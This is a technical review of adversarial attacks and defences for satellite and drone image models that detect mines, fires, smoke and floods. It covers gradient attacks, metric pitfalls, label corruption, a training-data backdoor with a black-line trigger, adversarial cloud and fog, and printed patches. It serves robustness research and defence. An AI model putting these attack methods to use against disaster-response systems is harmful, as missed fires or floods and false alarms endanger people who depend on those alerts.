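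Brightness itself had little effect. Making the whole image lighter by 0.05 shifted average brightness 500 times as much as the random noise did, but only about 1% of the forest patches changed label. The detector therefore seems to depend on how much neighbouring pixels differ. This is consistent with its training images, in which preserved forest looks fairly uniform from above, while a mine exposes soil, water and roads. The network could separate the two by texture alone, without learning the shape of a mine.

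The effects of random noise add up here instead of cancelling out as they usually do, because every grain makes the patch a little rougher. The detector could therefore fail on a noisy sensor even without an attacker.

Grupioni and colleagues blame the dataset more than the network. All their patches without mines show preserved forest, so the network's perfect record on clean forest comes partly from an easy test. They want to add bare soil, shallow water, farmland, roads and burn scars before they try any defence. The study also covers only one small network, so its 5% and 100% figures should not be applied to other detectors, though its testing method transfers much better.

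### Why fire and flood models need the same test

Disaster classes also differ in texture, so a perturbation that makes an image grainy could cause both false fire alarms and missed floods. Flames and rubble look rough from the air, and a network that relies on roughness might detect fires and collapsed buildings in a grainy picture of an ordinary town. Calm floodwater and thick smoke look smooth, so a network that relies on smoothness might miss them in the same grain. Nobody seems to have tested this on a disaster classifier.

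Attacks may be especially likely to move images between "fire" and "normal". Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, attacked several networks trained on ordinary aerial scenes and found that the wrong labels were concentrated in a few classes, usually ones whose features in the network were already similar to those of the correct class. In Kose and Zhou's results on clean images, the most common error is labelling a normal scene as fire, so the network's features for these two classes are probably similar too.

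If an attack made a detector label every normal frame "fire", as FGSM made a classifier label every forest patch "mining", the people checking the alerts could not keep up, and a real fire would be lost among the false alarms. The results for small mines suggest that attacks could also make detectors miss real fires. A new fire fills few pixels, so it may be the easiest kind to hide with a very small perturbation.

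This asymmetry could be tested with little more than Kose and Zhou already had. The test would start with the images that the model labels correctly and record which labels the attack produces for each true class. Two targeted attacks would measure the errors directly, one pushing fires and floods towards "normal" and the other pushing normal scenes towards "fire". Perturbation budgets should start well below 4/255, since most of the damage in Kose and Zhou's table had occurred by that point. Comparing random and low-pass noise would show whether fine texture is the cause. The test set would have to be larger, because with 100 images per class the margin of error can reach 10 percentage points either way.

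### How few attacks there are

Other tests are lacking even though images are available. *Aerial Imagery Pile burn detection using Deep Learning* (Shamsoshoara, Afghah and colleagues, 2020) presents FLAME, a dataset containing labelled drone video of burning debris piles in an Arizona pine forest. No gradient-based attack seems to have been published on classifiers trained on FLAME or on classifiers of satellite fire patches. Mei and colleagues list 16 attacks on remote sensing classifiers from 2018 to 2022. The ones they describe involve ordinary scenes, radar targets and drone control, with no mention of fire or flood.

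More tests may follow, since the KIOS CoE at the University of Cyprus lists the AIDERv2 dataset for adversarial attack experiments in the GuardAI project. The aerial classification results that Pikoulis and colleagues have reported from the project so far use a different dataset, AID.

Kose and Zhou's result also comes from a single network, and the choice of network may matter. In Mei and colleagues' tests on AID, the transformer ViT-B/16 resisted the smallest FGSM attack best but was not among the top five against 10-step PGD. That top five included a ShuffleNet and a MobileNet, which are both small, fast networks. Small networks like those on drones may therefore be no easier to attack than a ResNet-50, but Kose and Zhou left tests of lighter networks for future work.

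## What attacks do to flood and fire maps, including infrared and radar images

An attack on a classifier has to change its single label, but an attack on a map can do serious damage while leaving nearly every pixel correct. Suppose that a satellite tile has 1,000,000 pixels, that 10,000 of them are burning, and that a model maps them all correctly. An attack then erases 8,000 of the burning pixels from the map and changes nothing else. The model still labels 992,000 pixels correctly, so its pixel accuracy is 99.2%. The predicted fire now covers only 2,000 pixels of the real one, so the IoU for fire is

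2,000 / 10,000 = 0.20

The mean IoU over fire and background is about 0.60, which suggests a mediocre map, although four-fifths of the fire has disappeared from it.

IoU also falls more for missed pixels than for the same number of false ones. If the attack had added 8,000 false fire pixels instead, pixel accuracy would again be 99.2%, but the IoU would be 10,000/18,000, or 0.56. It would take 40,000 false pixels to bring the IoU down to 0.20. This suits fire maps, where a missed pixel usually does more harm than a false one, but an IoU of 0.20 could still result from either kind of error. Recall and precision distinguish the two. Erasing 8,000 fire pixels gives a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 1.00, while adding 40,000 false ones reverses those values.

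### Scoring rules that can hide an attack

*SpaSE-UNet3D* (Mavros and Katsaros, 2026) maps active fires with VIIRS, a sensor on American weather satellites. Each VIIRS pixel is 375 metres across and covers about 14 hectares, and fire typically fills less than 1% of an image patch. Mavros and Katsaros kept their network's weights fixed and changed only the scoring rules and the list of test fires, and its F1 score fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The twelve earlier networks on the same benchmark differ from one another by about as much.

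One of these rules would badly distort a robustness test. The benchmark's original code scores each day of a fire separately, and gives a perfect 1.0 when the reference map shows no fire and the network predicts none. An attack that erased every fire from every map would not change these perfect scores, while one that added a single false fire pixel to each fire-free day would reduce them all to zero.

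A simple check shows how a paper has averaged its scores. When F1 and IoU come from one pooled count of pixels for one class, they obey

IoU = F1 / (2 − F1)

In the worked example, F1 is 0.33 and IoU is 0.20, which agrees with the formula. Mavros and Katsaros noticed that the best earlier network on their benchmark had an F1 of 0.823 and an IoU of 0.727, although the formula gives an IoU of 0.699 for that F1. The mismatch led them to the day-by-day averaging.

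### No direct tests of fire or flood maps

There seems to be no published white-box attack on a model that maps floods, burnt areas or active fires, so the effect of such an attack on fire or flood IoU is unknown. Mavros and Katsaros test their network only on unaltered images. The closest fire study, *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (2024), adds noise and patches to camera pictures of smoke.

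The EU project TEMA develops mapping tools for wildfires and floods, so it would be a natural place for such a test. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary on the EU's research database CORDIS, covers the work up to May 2024. It reports that methods from the German Aerospace Center raised IoU by 23% for burnt areas and 10% for floods, but gives no scores under attack. The project's CORDIS page, *Trusted Extremely Precise Mapping and Prediction for Emergency Management*, lists two reports on "algorithms for extreme data analytics", but their short descriptions do not mention attacks either.

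Halmosi and colleagues reduced an undefended street-scene model to a score of zero. Fire and flood maps come from the same kinds of network, so a flood model probably would not withstand the same attack. But results on street scenes cannot show whether it would miss water or mark water where there is none.

### A satellite test on maps of change

The best current evidence from satellite images comes from a related task called semantic change detection. A network compares two images of the same place from different dates, marks the pixels that changed, and labels what was there before and after, such as a field that became a building. Burnt-area and flood maps often use the same kind of comparison, because ash and floodwater are easier to recognise alongside an image from before the event.

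Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked six networks on four datasets of cities, cropland and dry land. All the images were ordinary colour, and the task did not involve fires or floods. The attack budget was 2/255, half the smallest budget Kose and Zhou used on their disaster classifier. PGD took 10 steps of 0.5/255, enough to use the whole budget.

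The main score is an F-score from 0 to 100 that counts a changed pixel as correct only if the network both detects the change and assigns the right classes. The six networks' average scores across the four datasets ranged from 61.5 to 76.0 on clean images and from 8.0 to 11.3 under attack. Each network lost 85% to 90% of its score, although their designs differ widely.

When the attack targeted the final labels, the F-score for the simpler task of finding where the land had changed fell by only 23% to 32%. When Yu and colleagues aimed PGD at the outline of the change instead, it fell by 70% to 86%. For one network, EGMSNet, the loss rose from 23% to 86% with the same budget. The smaller losses are therefore little reassurance for flood maps, which mainly need to show where the water is. A tester has to aim the attack at the output that people will use. Attacking all the outputs together damaged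 the final labels less, on average, than attacking those labels alone.

Changing only one of the two images was enough to cause serious errors. PGD cut the main score by 60% to 73% when it altered only the earlier image, and by 53% to 70% when it altered only the later one. Altering only the earlier image also lowered the score for the later date by 30% to 59%. If someone altered the archived image from before a fire, a burnt-area map made this way could be wrong even if the image of the fire itself was untouched.

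### How strong the attack was

One FGSM step reduced the networks' main score by 47% to 60%, while PGD reduced it by 85% to 90%. Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect in a segmentation model for everyday photographs, where FGSM roughly halved the mIoU, from 76.64% to 36.76%.

Random noise lowered the change-detection score by at most 0.05%. The comparison with the attack is not quite fair, because the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5/255 and typically changed a pixel value by no more than a quarter of the attack's limit. The mining detector described earlier often failed under noise of 4/255, and these results do not rule out the same weakness in the change detector.

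The attack could also have been stronger. Iterative FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, did slightly more damage than PGD to all six networks, which suggests that ten steps from a random start were not quite enough. Yu and colleagues also did not use attacks designed for segmentation, such as SegPGD or CosPGD, so the networks may be even less robust than they appeared in these tests.

### Perturbations that do not transfer

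The attack was far weaker when the attacker used a substitute network. Perturbations cut the main score by 88.11% on average when Yu and colleagues computed them on the target network, and by 4.43% when they computed them on one of the other five networks. This goes against the common finding that perturbations transfer between networks, and suggests that keeping a model private helps protect it.

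The strongest transfer was between two networks with the same encoder, the part that extracts features from the image. Perturbations computed on CPGNet cut BGSNet's score by 26.59%, and those computed on BGSNet cut CPGNet's by 12.76%. Transfer between fire and flood models that share a public starting network may be closer to these figures than to the average. Yu and colleagues warn against treating the low average as a sign of security, because they did not try methods that improve transfer or attacks that query the target. The perturbation budget was also very small, and larger perturbations might transfer better.

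### Hidden, invented and mislabelled changes

Yu and colleagues also counted each kind of error separately. The table gives the range across the six networks, in percent. The first column of figures is the share of correctly detected changes that the attack hid. The second is the share of unchanged pixels that the network marked as changed under attack. The third is the share of real changes still detected under attack that had a wrong "before" or "after" label.

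| Dataset | Changes hidden | Unchanged pixels marked as changed | Detected changes with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiUCD-Mini (city, 0.1 m pixels) | 2–19 | 5–18 | 99–100 |
| JL1 (cropland, 0.75 m) | 2–44 | 18–67 | 97–100 |
| SECOND (city, 0.5–3 m) | 3–32 | 24–47 | 95–99 |
| LandsatSCD (dry land, 30 m) | 16–35 | 4–24 | 70–91 |

False changes can cover more of a map than real ones even when their percentage looks modest, because most land does not change. If 10% of a tile had changed, a rate of 20% in the middle column would mean that false changes covered 18% of the tile (20% of the unchanged 90%), almost twice the area of the real change.

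Whether the attack mainly hid real changes or created false ones depended on the network as well as the images. On the cropland dataset, it hid 6% of the changes from HRSCD4 and caused that network to mark 67% of the unchanged land as changed. For FoBa, on the same images, it hid 44% of the changes and produced false changes on 20% of the unchanged land. An attack that causes false alarms in one flood model could therefore cause missed floods in another trained on the same data, so each model needs its own test. The Landsat images, with pixels 30 metres across, are the closest to the satellite data used for fires and floods. On them, the attack hid at least 16% of the changes from every network.

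No land-cover class was consistently the easiest to attack. Yu and colleagues warn that a rare class can look robust when the model was already bad at detecting it, which applies directly to fire. Suppose an attack lowers a model's F-score from 5 to 4 for fire and from 80 to 20 for buildings. The fire score has dropped by only 20%, compared with 75% for buildings, but the model could barely detect fire even on clean images. Yu and colleagues recommend publishing each class's clean score and size beside its score under attack.

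They also advise stating which output the attack targeted, which images it could change, the budget, the starting point, the settings, the preprocessing, and how the test treated pixels without valid labels. The last item matters a great deal for fire maps. Mavros and Katsaros found that their benchmark's code turned missing labels into "no fire", and that two of its 17 test fires had no active-fire labels. Correctly mapping those two fires would therefore lower a network's score, and an attack that erased them from its map would raise it.

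### What infrared bands change

Yu and colleagues' networks took three bands as input, whereas Sentinel-2 records 13. A network that used all 13 would give an attacker more values to change. In the linear fire classifier used earlier to explain FGSM, a budget of 4/255 could shift a three-band image's score by 2.36. With 13 bands and weights of the same average size, the shift would be 13/3 times as large, or about 10.2. A real network might use smaller weights for each band, which would reduce the effect.

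The extra bands also carry distinctive physical information. *Scale-based Approach for Active Wildfire Segmentation on Satellite Imagery* (2026) notes that shortwave infrared improves fire detection because it responds to very hot surfaces and is less affected by smoke. If a network relied mainly on the brightness of such a band, an attacker limited to small pixel changes might struggle to hide an intense fire. For example, a burning pixel 50 levels above the network's threshold would still be 42 levels above it after an attack lowered its brightness by 8.

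Faint fires would be much more exposed than bright ones. In Mavros and Katsaros's results on unaltered images, the missed pixels cluster at the edges of large fires, where the signal is borderline. Their lowest score is for the Blue Ridge fire, whose signal is faint, often confined to one pixel and obscured by smoke. A small perturbation could push these pixels across a threshold most easily. No one has tested this, and a network that also uses texture and surroundings might miss bright fires too.

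### A consistency check in the infrared

Several bands also give a defender something to compare. Ortiz, Fuentes and colleagues, in *On the Defense Against Adversarial Examples Beyond the Visible Spectrum*, tried this on 16-band images from the WorldView-3 satellite. The study is undated but probably from about 2018, since its newest references are from that year. The task was to label ten kinds of object and land cover, and the check used two neighbouring shortwave-infrared bands, at about 1,570 and 1,730 nanometres:

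wetness = (b₁₅₇₀ − b₁₇₃₀) / (b₁₅₇₀ + b₁₇₃₀)

This index tends to be uniform across the objects in a scene. A gradient-based attack can raise one band and lower the other at the same pixel. If both bands have a value of 100 and an attack changes each by 2 in opposite directions, the index moves from 0 to 0.02. These changes show up as grain in an otherwise smooth picture of the index, although a person looking at the original image would not notice them.

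Ortiz and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the grain, using only FGSM images with a budget of 8. They then tested it on four versions of FGSM, two of them iterative. Its accuracy was between 83% and 95% at a budget of 2, 99% at 4, and 100% at 8 and above. They do not report how often it flagged clean images, which would determine whether a fire service could tolerate it.

These figures apply only to an attacker who does not know about the check, as Ortiz and colleagues state. An attacker who did know could multiply both bands by the same factor, which leaves the index unchanged, or alter only the other 14 bands.

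The check might also work less well in a disaster. Fire is extremely bright in shortwave infrared, and floodwater changes how wet the ground looks, so a clean image of either may lack the uniform index that the check depends on and could set it off by mistake.

### Colour and infrared together

Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, tested whether adding a band makes a model more robust. They trained segmentation networks on satellite images of three American cities, using colour, near-infrared, or both. Near-infrared lies just beyond visible red and, unlike shortwave infrared, does not show heat. The models that used both combined the two inputs either at the start ("early fusion") or after separate networks had processed each one ("late fusion").

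Bishoff and colleagues used data poisoning, so their results give little evidence about perturbations added to an image at test time. In one version, they added a black line to 10% of the training images and relabelled the trees in them as buildings. The trained network then labelled over 92% of tree pixels as buildings whenever the line appeared. A black square also worked, as did replacing buildings with pictures of foliage without changing the labels. Success rates ranged from 88.9% to 93.7% across all inputs and attacks.

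Bishoff and colleagues conclude that adding a near-infrared band makes models more accurate but less robust to attack. Their results only weakly support the loss of robustness. The poisoning attack succeeded more often against the models combining colour and near-infrared than against the colour model in four of six comparisons, and less often in the other two. The largest gap was 1.3 percentage points. They measured how much clean accuracy varied between repeated training runs, but not how much the attack's success rate varied. It is safer to conclude that near-infrared made no clear difference to the poisoning attack's success.

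It made a large difference under simulated snow and haze. The table gives the IoU over all classes and for water alone. The snow and haze figures are averages over five severity levels.

| Input | Clean, all | Snow, all | Haze, all | Clean, water | Snow, water | Haze, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Near-infrared | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
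| Both, early fusion | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both, late fusion | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Across all classes, both combined models beat the colour model in snow and haze. Part of this advantage comes from the test design, because Bishoff and colleagues made the simulated weather weaker in near-infrared, as it is in reality. But in haze, both combined models mapped water worse than the colour model did, even though they included the near-infrared band and a model using that band alone scored 0.82. The water in this test is ordinary rivers and lakes, but the result is still a reason to check the water score separately when adding a band to a flood model.

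### Radar maps and corrupted labels

Flood mapping depends heavily on radar, and in the closest study of radar maps, the attack is also on the training data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models for Inland Water Body Segmentation*, Kothari, Murali and colleagues (2025) use "adversarial" to describe errors in hand-drawn labels. They did not compute perturbations from gradients or alter any radar images.

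They cut 1,263 tiles of 512 × 512 pixels from Sentinel-1 images of the Amazon basin and made the water labels from matching Sentinel-2 images. They then narrowed the rivers in a third of the training and validation labels by eroding the water, widened them in another third by dilating it, and left the rest correct. People who trace riverbanks by hand make similar mistakes. They trained a U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on these labels for 20 epochs. The table gives its scores on 253 test tiles. Specificity is the share of land that the network correctly labels as land.

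| Limit on corrupted pixels | IoU | Dice | Recall | Specificity | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.869 | 0.971 | 0.955 |
| 17% | 0.814 | 0.758 | 0.854 | 0.979 | 0.952 |
| 20% | 0.790 | 0.725 | 0.830 | 0.981 | 0.946 |
| 25% | 0.708 | 0.597 | 0.759 | 0.984 | 0.920 |
| 30% | 0.496 | 0.253 | 0.588 | 0.996 | 0.828 |

The fall is probably steeper than the IoU column shows. Dice and F1 are the same formula for a single class, yet Kothari and colleagues report a Dice score of 0.253 and an F1 of 0.567 for the same network at 30%. These figures are consistent if Dice covers only water, while F1 and IoU average water with the much easier land class. In that case, converting Dice to IoU gives roughly 0.63 for water with correct labels and 0.15 at the 30% limit, where pixel accuracy is still 83%.

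Recall fell while specificity rose, so the network missed more and more of the rivers but hardly ever marked land as water. Missing water is the more dangerous error in a flood. One likely cause is that erosion removed all the water from some training labels, which taught the network that a river was land. Kothari and colleagues also found that the network's raw output became blurred. They then used a cut-off of 0.5 to separate water from land. A lower cut-off might recover some of the missed water, but they did not try one.

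The paper describes the U-Net as robust to high levels of corruption because its scores barely change at corruption levels up to 17%. The design of the experiment may explain much of this. The percentages are upper limits that erosion often could not reach, because it has nothing left to remove once a river is gone. The middle of a river also stays correctly labelled in the untouched and dilated thirds of the data, so the network trains on the correct label there about twice as often as the wrong one. An attacker who chose which labels to corrupt, instead of eroding and dilating at random, could probably do more damage with fewer changes.

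All four networks that Kothari and colleagues trained on the uncorrupted labels also had trouble with narrow tributaries, which matters for floods because even a thin channel can cut off a village. The U-Net's errors on these tributaries grew as the researchers corrupted more labels.

In the journal version of the study, Kothari, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) compared several architectures and found that the U-Net's performance held steady and then dropped sharply, while most of the others declined gradually. Mask2Former, a transformer, did not fit the pattern, which they attribute partly to the small dataset. A newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026), extends tests of label errors to burn scars and to floods in radar images.

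## Noise, patches, cloud and haze

Sensor noise, haze, cloud and rain on the lens degrade aerial images. Researchers imitate these effects by adding random noise, blur or simulated weather to test images, which *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) calls common-corruption testing. Most of the attacks described so far rely on gradients, but a tester here only needs to be able to run the model, not know its weights. The changes are usually visible to a person.

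Corruption tests measure how a model handles a typical bad image, while PGD searches for the most damaging change within a small limit. A model can pass one test and fail the other, as the linear fire classifier in the earlier example did.

Haze and cloud pose an additional problem for fire detectors because they look a lot like the smoke the detectors have to find. In most other aerial tasks, smoke and cloud only obscure the view.

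### Noise on smoke cameras

In *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (journal version January 2025), Ryo Ide and Lei Yang describe WARP (Wildfire Adversarial Robustness Procedure), a test they designed for models that detect wildfire smoke. Their images come from cameras on the ground, so the results don't cover drone or satellite imagery. WARP uses no gradients, despite the "adversarial" in its name.

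Ide and Yang compared two networks that draw boxes around smoke. YOLOv8n, a convolutional network (CNN) with 3.2 million weights, builds up its analysis from small neighbouring areas of the image. RT-DETR-l, a transformer with 33 million weights, relates distant parts of the image to each other. Both were trained on 2,704 images. The 1,661 test images all showed smoke.

The first test adds Gaussian noise to the whole image:

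x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr

Here r is a random number drawn separately for each pixel value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ is the standard deviation of the image's pixel values, and a is the noise level, which Ide and Yang raised from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.001. They measured the percentage loss in mean average precision (mAP), a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely a box must fit the smoke.

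The gap between the networks was widest at a = 0.210, where YOLOv8n, the CNN, lost 50.82% of its mAP and RT-DETR-l, the transformer, lost 86.53%. The transformer's loss was about 70% larger than the CNN's (86.53/50.82 ≈ 1.70). The abstract's statement that transformers at times showed "over 70% precision degradation" probably comes from this ratio, and it understates the transformer's actual loss. At a = 0.4, YOLOv8n lost 89.53% and RT-DETR-l lost 99.23%, so neither network was of much use.

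The formula darkens the image as well as adding noise. At a = 0.210, a pixel value of 200 falls to 158 before any noise is added. This drop of 42 levels is about five times the common attack budget of 8/255, although Ide and Yang describe the result as barely visible apart from the dimming. Testing darkening alone would show how much of the loss comes from the noise.

The networks also seemed to fail in different ways. In Ide and Yang's examples, YOLOv8n began to miss smoke that was not clearly white, which would delay an alarm, while RT-DETR-l began to mark empty sky as smoke. Ide and Yang did not count these errors, and their test set had smoke in every image, so it could not give a false-alarm rate for days without smoke. They suspect that RT-DETR-l, the transformer, did worse because it had so little training data, since other studies have found transformers more resistant to noise than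 CNNs.

### A small cloud in 625 places

In WARP's second test, Ide and Yang pasted a 25 × 25 pixel picture of a white cloud into each image. They divided the image into a grid of 625 cells and tried the cloud in every cell, which gave each network just over a million altered images. They recorded how often the cloud made a network miss smoke it had found before (α), how often the cloud made a network report smoke in an image where it had found none (β), and how often a network drew a box around the cloud itself (γ).

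The cloud almost never hid smoke, with nine cases for YOLOv8n and none for RT-DETR-l, calculated from the published α values. The networks also rarely mistook the cloud for smoke, with 32 cases for YOLOv8n and 98 for RT-DETR-l, or fewer than one in 10,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that both models "generally struggled" to tell the cloud patches from smoke. But γ, the measure of these mistakes, counts only boxes that closely fit the tiny cloud, so it would miss a larger box that merged the cloud with real smoke. Over 80% of the cases were in the middle fifth of the image, where smoke usually appears in this dataset.

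β is 0.495 for YOLOv8n and 0.337 for RT-DETR-l. By Ide and Yang's definition, β measures how often a cloud makes a network report smoke it had previously missed, but they discuss the values as if the cloud had overturned correct detections. The YOLOv8n value is also impossible. β is an average over all 1,661 images, and YOLOv8n missed the smoke in only 165 of them, so β cannot exceed 165/1,661, or 0.099. The RT-DETR-l value equals the maximum possible for that network, which would mean that a cloud placed anywhere made the network report smoke in every image where it had previously missed it. It is safest to disregard both values until someone repeats the test.

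Ide and Yang propose four ways to vary the training images:

- Add Gaussian noise at levels from about 0.1 to 0.4.
- Paste in cloud patches, both in the middle strip and higher in the sky.
- Combine images with and without smoke into collages. An earlier smoke-detection study found that this reduced false alarms, but it also shrinks smoke that is already small.
- Cut each image into quarters and enlarge them, which makes the smoke bigger, moves it away from the middle and produces some smoke-free examples.

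Ide and Yang say in their abstract that these techniques improve precision and robustness, but they did not train a network with any of them, so nobody knows how much each would help or hurt.

### When cloud looks like smoke from above

*Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery via CBAM-Augmented EfficientNet* (Chodavarapu, 2026) gives much stronger evidence that cloud can fool a smoke model. Its network grades smoke in satellite images as light, moderate or heavy and estimates its own uncertainty. The table shows the network's results on altered images.

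| Change to the image | Accuracy | Mean uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 0.074 |
| Mild blur | 89.4% | 0.111 |
| Strong blur | 87.9% | 0.130 |
| Mild noise | 47.3% | 0.049 |
| Strong noise | 45.3% | 0.044 |
| Mild cloud | 43.7% | 0.032 |
| Strong cloud | 44.6% | 0.043 |

Blur did little harm, and the network's uncertainty rose as it should. Cloud and noise halved the network's accuracy but lowered its uncertainty. This undermines the workflow that Chodavarapu suggests, in which people check the uncertain images and the system accepts any result with an uncertainty below 0.03. Under mild cloud the average uncertainty was 0.032, just above that limit, so many wrong grades would probably pass unchecked.

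According to Chodavarapu, the network consistently mistook cloud for heavy smoke. That can't be the whole explanation if the test used the same 6,299 images throughout, because grading them all "heavy" would have scored 52%. The labels are also weak, because Chodavarapu calculated them from the colours of the same images rather than from measurements of smoke. The network may therefore have learned little more than a colour formula that cloud easily upsets. The proposed remedies are to screen out cloudy images first and to add shortwave-infrared bands, in which smoke and cloud look different.

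Haze seems more manageable for flood maps. *High-Resolution Flood Mapping With Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 via Misalignment-Robust Cross-Sensor Learning* (2026) reports an F1 score of 87.7% for water in hazy Sentinel-2 scenes, equivalent to an IoU of about 0.78. The colour model that Bishoff and colleagues tested scored only 0.38 for water in simulated haze, but the two studies used different images, so the gap proves little. The newer model's training set deliberately included haze, cloud shadow and dense cities. Its developers credit those scenes with making it more robust, but the score in haze does not show how much they helped.

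### Cloud and fog computed with gradients

Some attacks look like weather but still depend on gradients. In 2024, Sun, Fu and colleagues, in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, described a cloud of this kind. The task was to outline the objects that stand out in an aerial image, such as ships or buildings. They created a cloudy image from a clear one, I, with the formula

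cloudy image = I · E · (1 − M) + M

M is the cloud's thickness at each pixel, and E sets the brightness of the ground. The attack starts from an ordinary random cloud and takes ten gradient steps, changing M by at most 0.03 (about 8 brightness levels out of 255) and E by at most 0.06. A second network penalises clouds that look unnatural.

The target network's F-measure, a score similar to F1, was 0.905 on clear images and 0.825 under ordinary cloud. It fell to 0.257 under the adversarial cloud, so the small computed adjustments lowered the score about seven times as much as the cloud itself. PGD lowered it further, to 0.138, but left visible flaws in the image. The adversarial cloud transferred poorly, lowering the scores of three other networks by only 0.07 to 0.09.

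*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) describes a fog attack called FogFool, tested on land-use classifiers with classes such as forest, river and golf course. FogFool generates a natural-looking fog pattern, blends 60% fog with 40% of the original image, then adjusts the fog in 20 gradient steps. Before the adjustment, most of the eight networks kept over 90% of their clean accuracy. Afterwards, they misclassified 96.79% of the images they had classified correctly in one dataset and 99.96% in the other.

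FogFool adjusts its fog pattern only slightly. Each of the 20 steps moves the pattern by at most 1/255, and the pattern makes up 48% of the final image (the rest of the fog is plain white). Apart from the effect of some light smoothing, the attack can therefore change a pixel value by at most 9.6 levels, which is close to the usual limit of 8/255. FogFool is in effect an ordinary white-box attack on a foggy picture, and its success does not mean that real fog is nearly as dangerous. Nobody could arrange real fog this precisely, so the attacker still needs access to the image file.

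However, an attacker may not need the target model's weights. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) presents a cloud attack that queries the model instead of using its gradients. Zhuang and colleagues used FogFool to compute fog on three networks at once, then tested it on five others. It succeeded on 51.58% of images in the smaller dataset and 83.74% in the larger one, compared with 50.60% and 76.25% for the best conventional attack. The comparison favours FogFool because it has no fixed perturbation budget, but these rates still suggest that keeping a model private protects it less than the change-detection results implied.

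Zhuang and colleagues removed the "cloud" class from the larger dataset before testing on it, because cloud looks too much like their fog. Designers of a fire model can't remove smoke in the same way. Added fog could make the model more likely to label an ordinary forest "smoke", even if the attacker doesn't use gradients, and fog computed with gradients might have the same effect while being much thinner. Hiding a real fire could be harder, because the fog itself looks like smoke. No one has tested either attack.

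### Removing the cloud

Sun and colleagues also built a defence, DefenseNet, a network trained to turn an attacked cloudy image back into a clear one before the detector processes it, so the detector needs no retraining. They trained one version from scratch and another based on an existing haze-removal network. The table gives the detector's F-measure, with JPEG compression for comparison. VMI-FGSM is a variant of iterative FGSM designed to transfer better between networks.

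| Image | No defence | JPEG | DefenseNet | DefenseNet, haze-removal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.832 |
| Adversarial cloud | 0.257 | 0.623 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| PGD on a cloudy image | 0.138 | 0.521 | 0.724 | 0.778 |
| VMI-FGSM on a cloudy image | 0.133 | 0.271 | 0.327 | 0.534 |

Both versions almost cancelled the effect of the adversarial cloud, which they had been trained against, but did much less against VMI-FGSM. The first version also lowered the score on ordinary cloudy images by 0.05, while the haze-removal version did not lower it. The more serious problem is that Sun and colleagues computed every attack on the detector alone, so these results do not show how well DefenseNet would withstand an adaptive attack.

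Simple filters may also be less useful against fog than against fine-grained noise. Zhuang and colleagues tried a defence that discards half the pixels and rebuilds a smoother image. On one network, FogFool still succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with about 23% for PGD and AutoAttack. Some of those errors may come from dense fog combined with a lossy filter. A test with unadjusted fog would show whether they do. The gap was smaller with JPEG compression on another network, where FogFool succeeded 30.1% of the time, AutoAttack 28.1% and PGD 21.6%.

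A defence that removes cloud could harm a fire detector more than the attack does. It might also remove thin smoke, which is a pale, partly transparent layer over the ground, much like the clouds that DefenseNet learns to erase. When cloud completely hides the ground in a flood image, the defence has to estimate what is underneath, and a network trained mostly on dry scenes might fill in dry land. Anyone planning to use such a defence should first measure how much real smoke or water the detector still finds on ordinary images.

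### Patches on drone detectors

In the GuardAI project's January 2026 report, Pikoulis and colleagues attacked a YOLOv5 detector by pasting patches onto objects in VisDrone, a set of drone images of street scenes. The table gives the detector's average precision and recall, and the attack success rate.

| Patch | Size in pixels | Average precision | Average recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
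| None | – | 0.993 | 0.996 | – |
| Random colours | 64 × 64 | 0.178 | 0.278 | 0.472 |
| Plain grey | 64 × 64 | 0.165 | 0.254 | 0.577 |
| White | 32 × 32 | 0.356 | 0.414 | 0.303 |
| Checkerboard | 32 × 32 | 0.343 | 0.397 | 0.434 |

Plain grey patches did more harm than random ones, although the difference in average precision is slight. The white and checkerboard patches had a quarter of the area, and the researchers did not rotate them or vary their position, so their lower success is little evidence that their patterns are less effective. The researchers did not optimise any of the patches.

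Pikoulis and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need a sophisticated pattern. A simpler explanation is that the patches covered the objects, which are often small in drone images. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, support this explanation with tests on vehicles seen from above, in which they compared each optimised patch with a control of the same size. The optimised pattern added at most 0.026 to the success rate on any of four detectors, so most of the apparent success came from putting any object on the vehicle.

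Printed patches are less reliable than digital ones. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from their printed decals, although their test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate they had found in simulation. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that patches around a car worked best in digital tests, but a patch on its roof worked best once printed. Simulating weather while computing the patches did not necessarily make them more effective.

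Patches of this size are irrelevant to most satellite fire and flood models. Woo and Lee's roof patch covers about one square metre, or 1% of a 10-metre Sentinel-2 pixel. A low-flying drone's camera could capture one clearly, but for fires the grey-patch result matters more as a warning that tree cover and thick smoke can hide flames just as a grey square hides a car. A detector that looks only for flames would probably miss such a fire, but one that also recognises smoke could still detect it. A fire service could find out which kind it has by testing the detector on some images with flames covered by a grey square and others with flames covered by real smoke.

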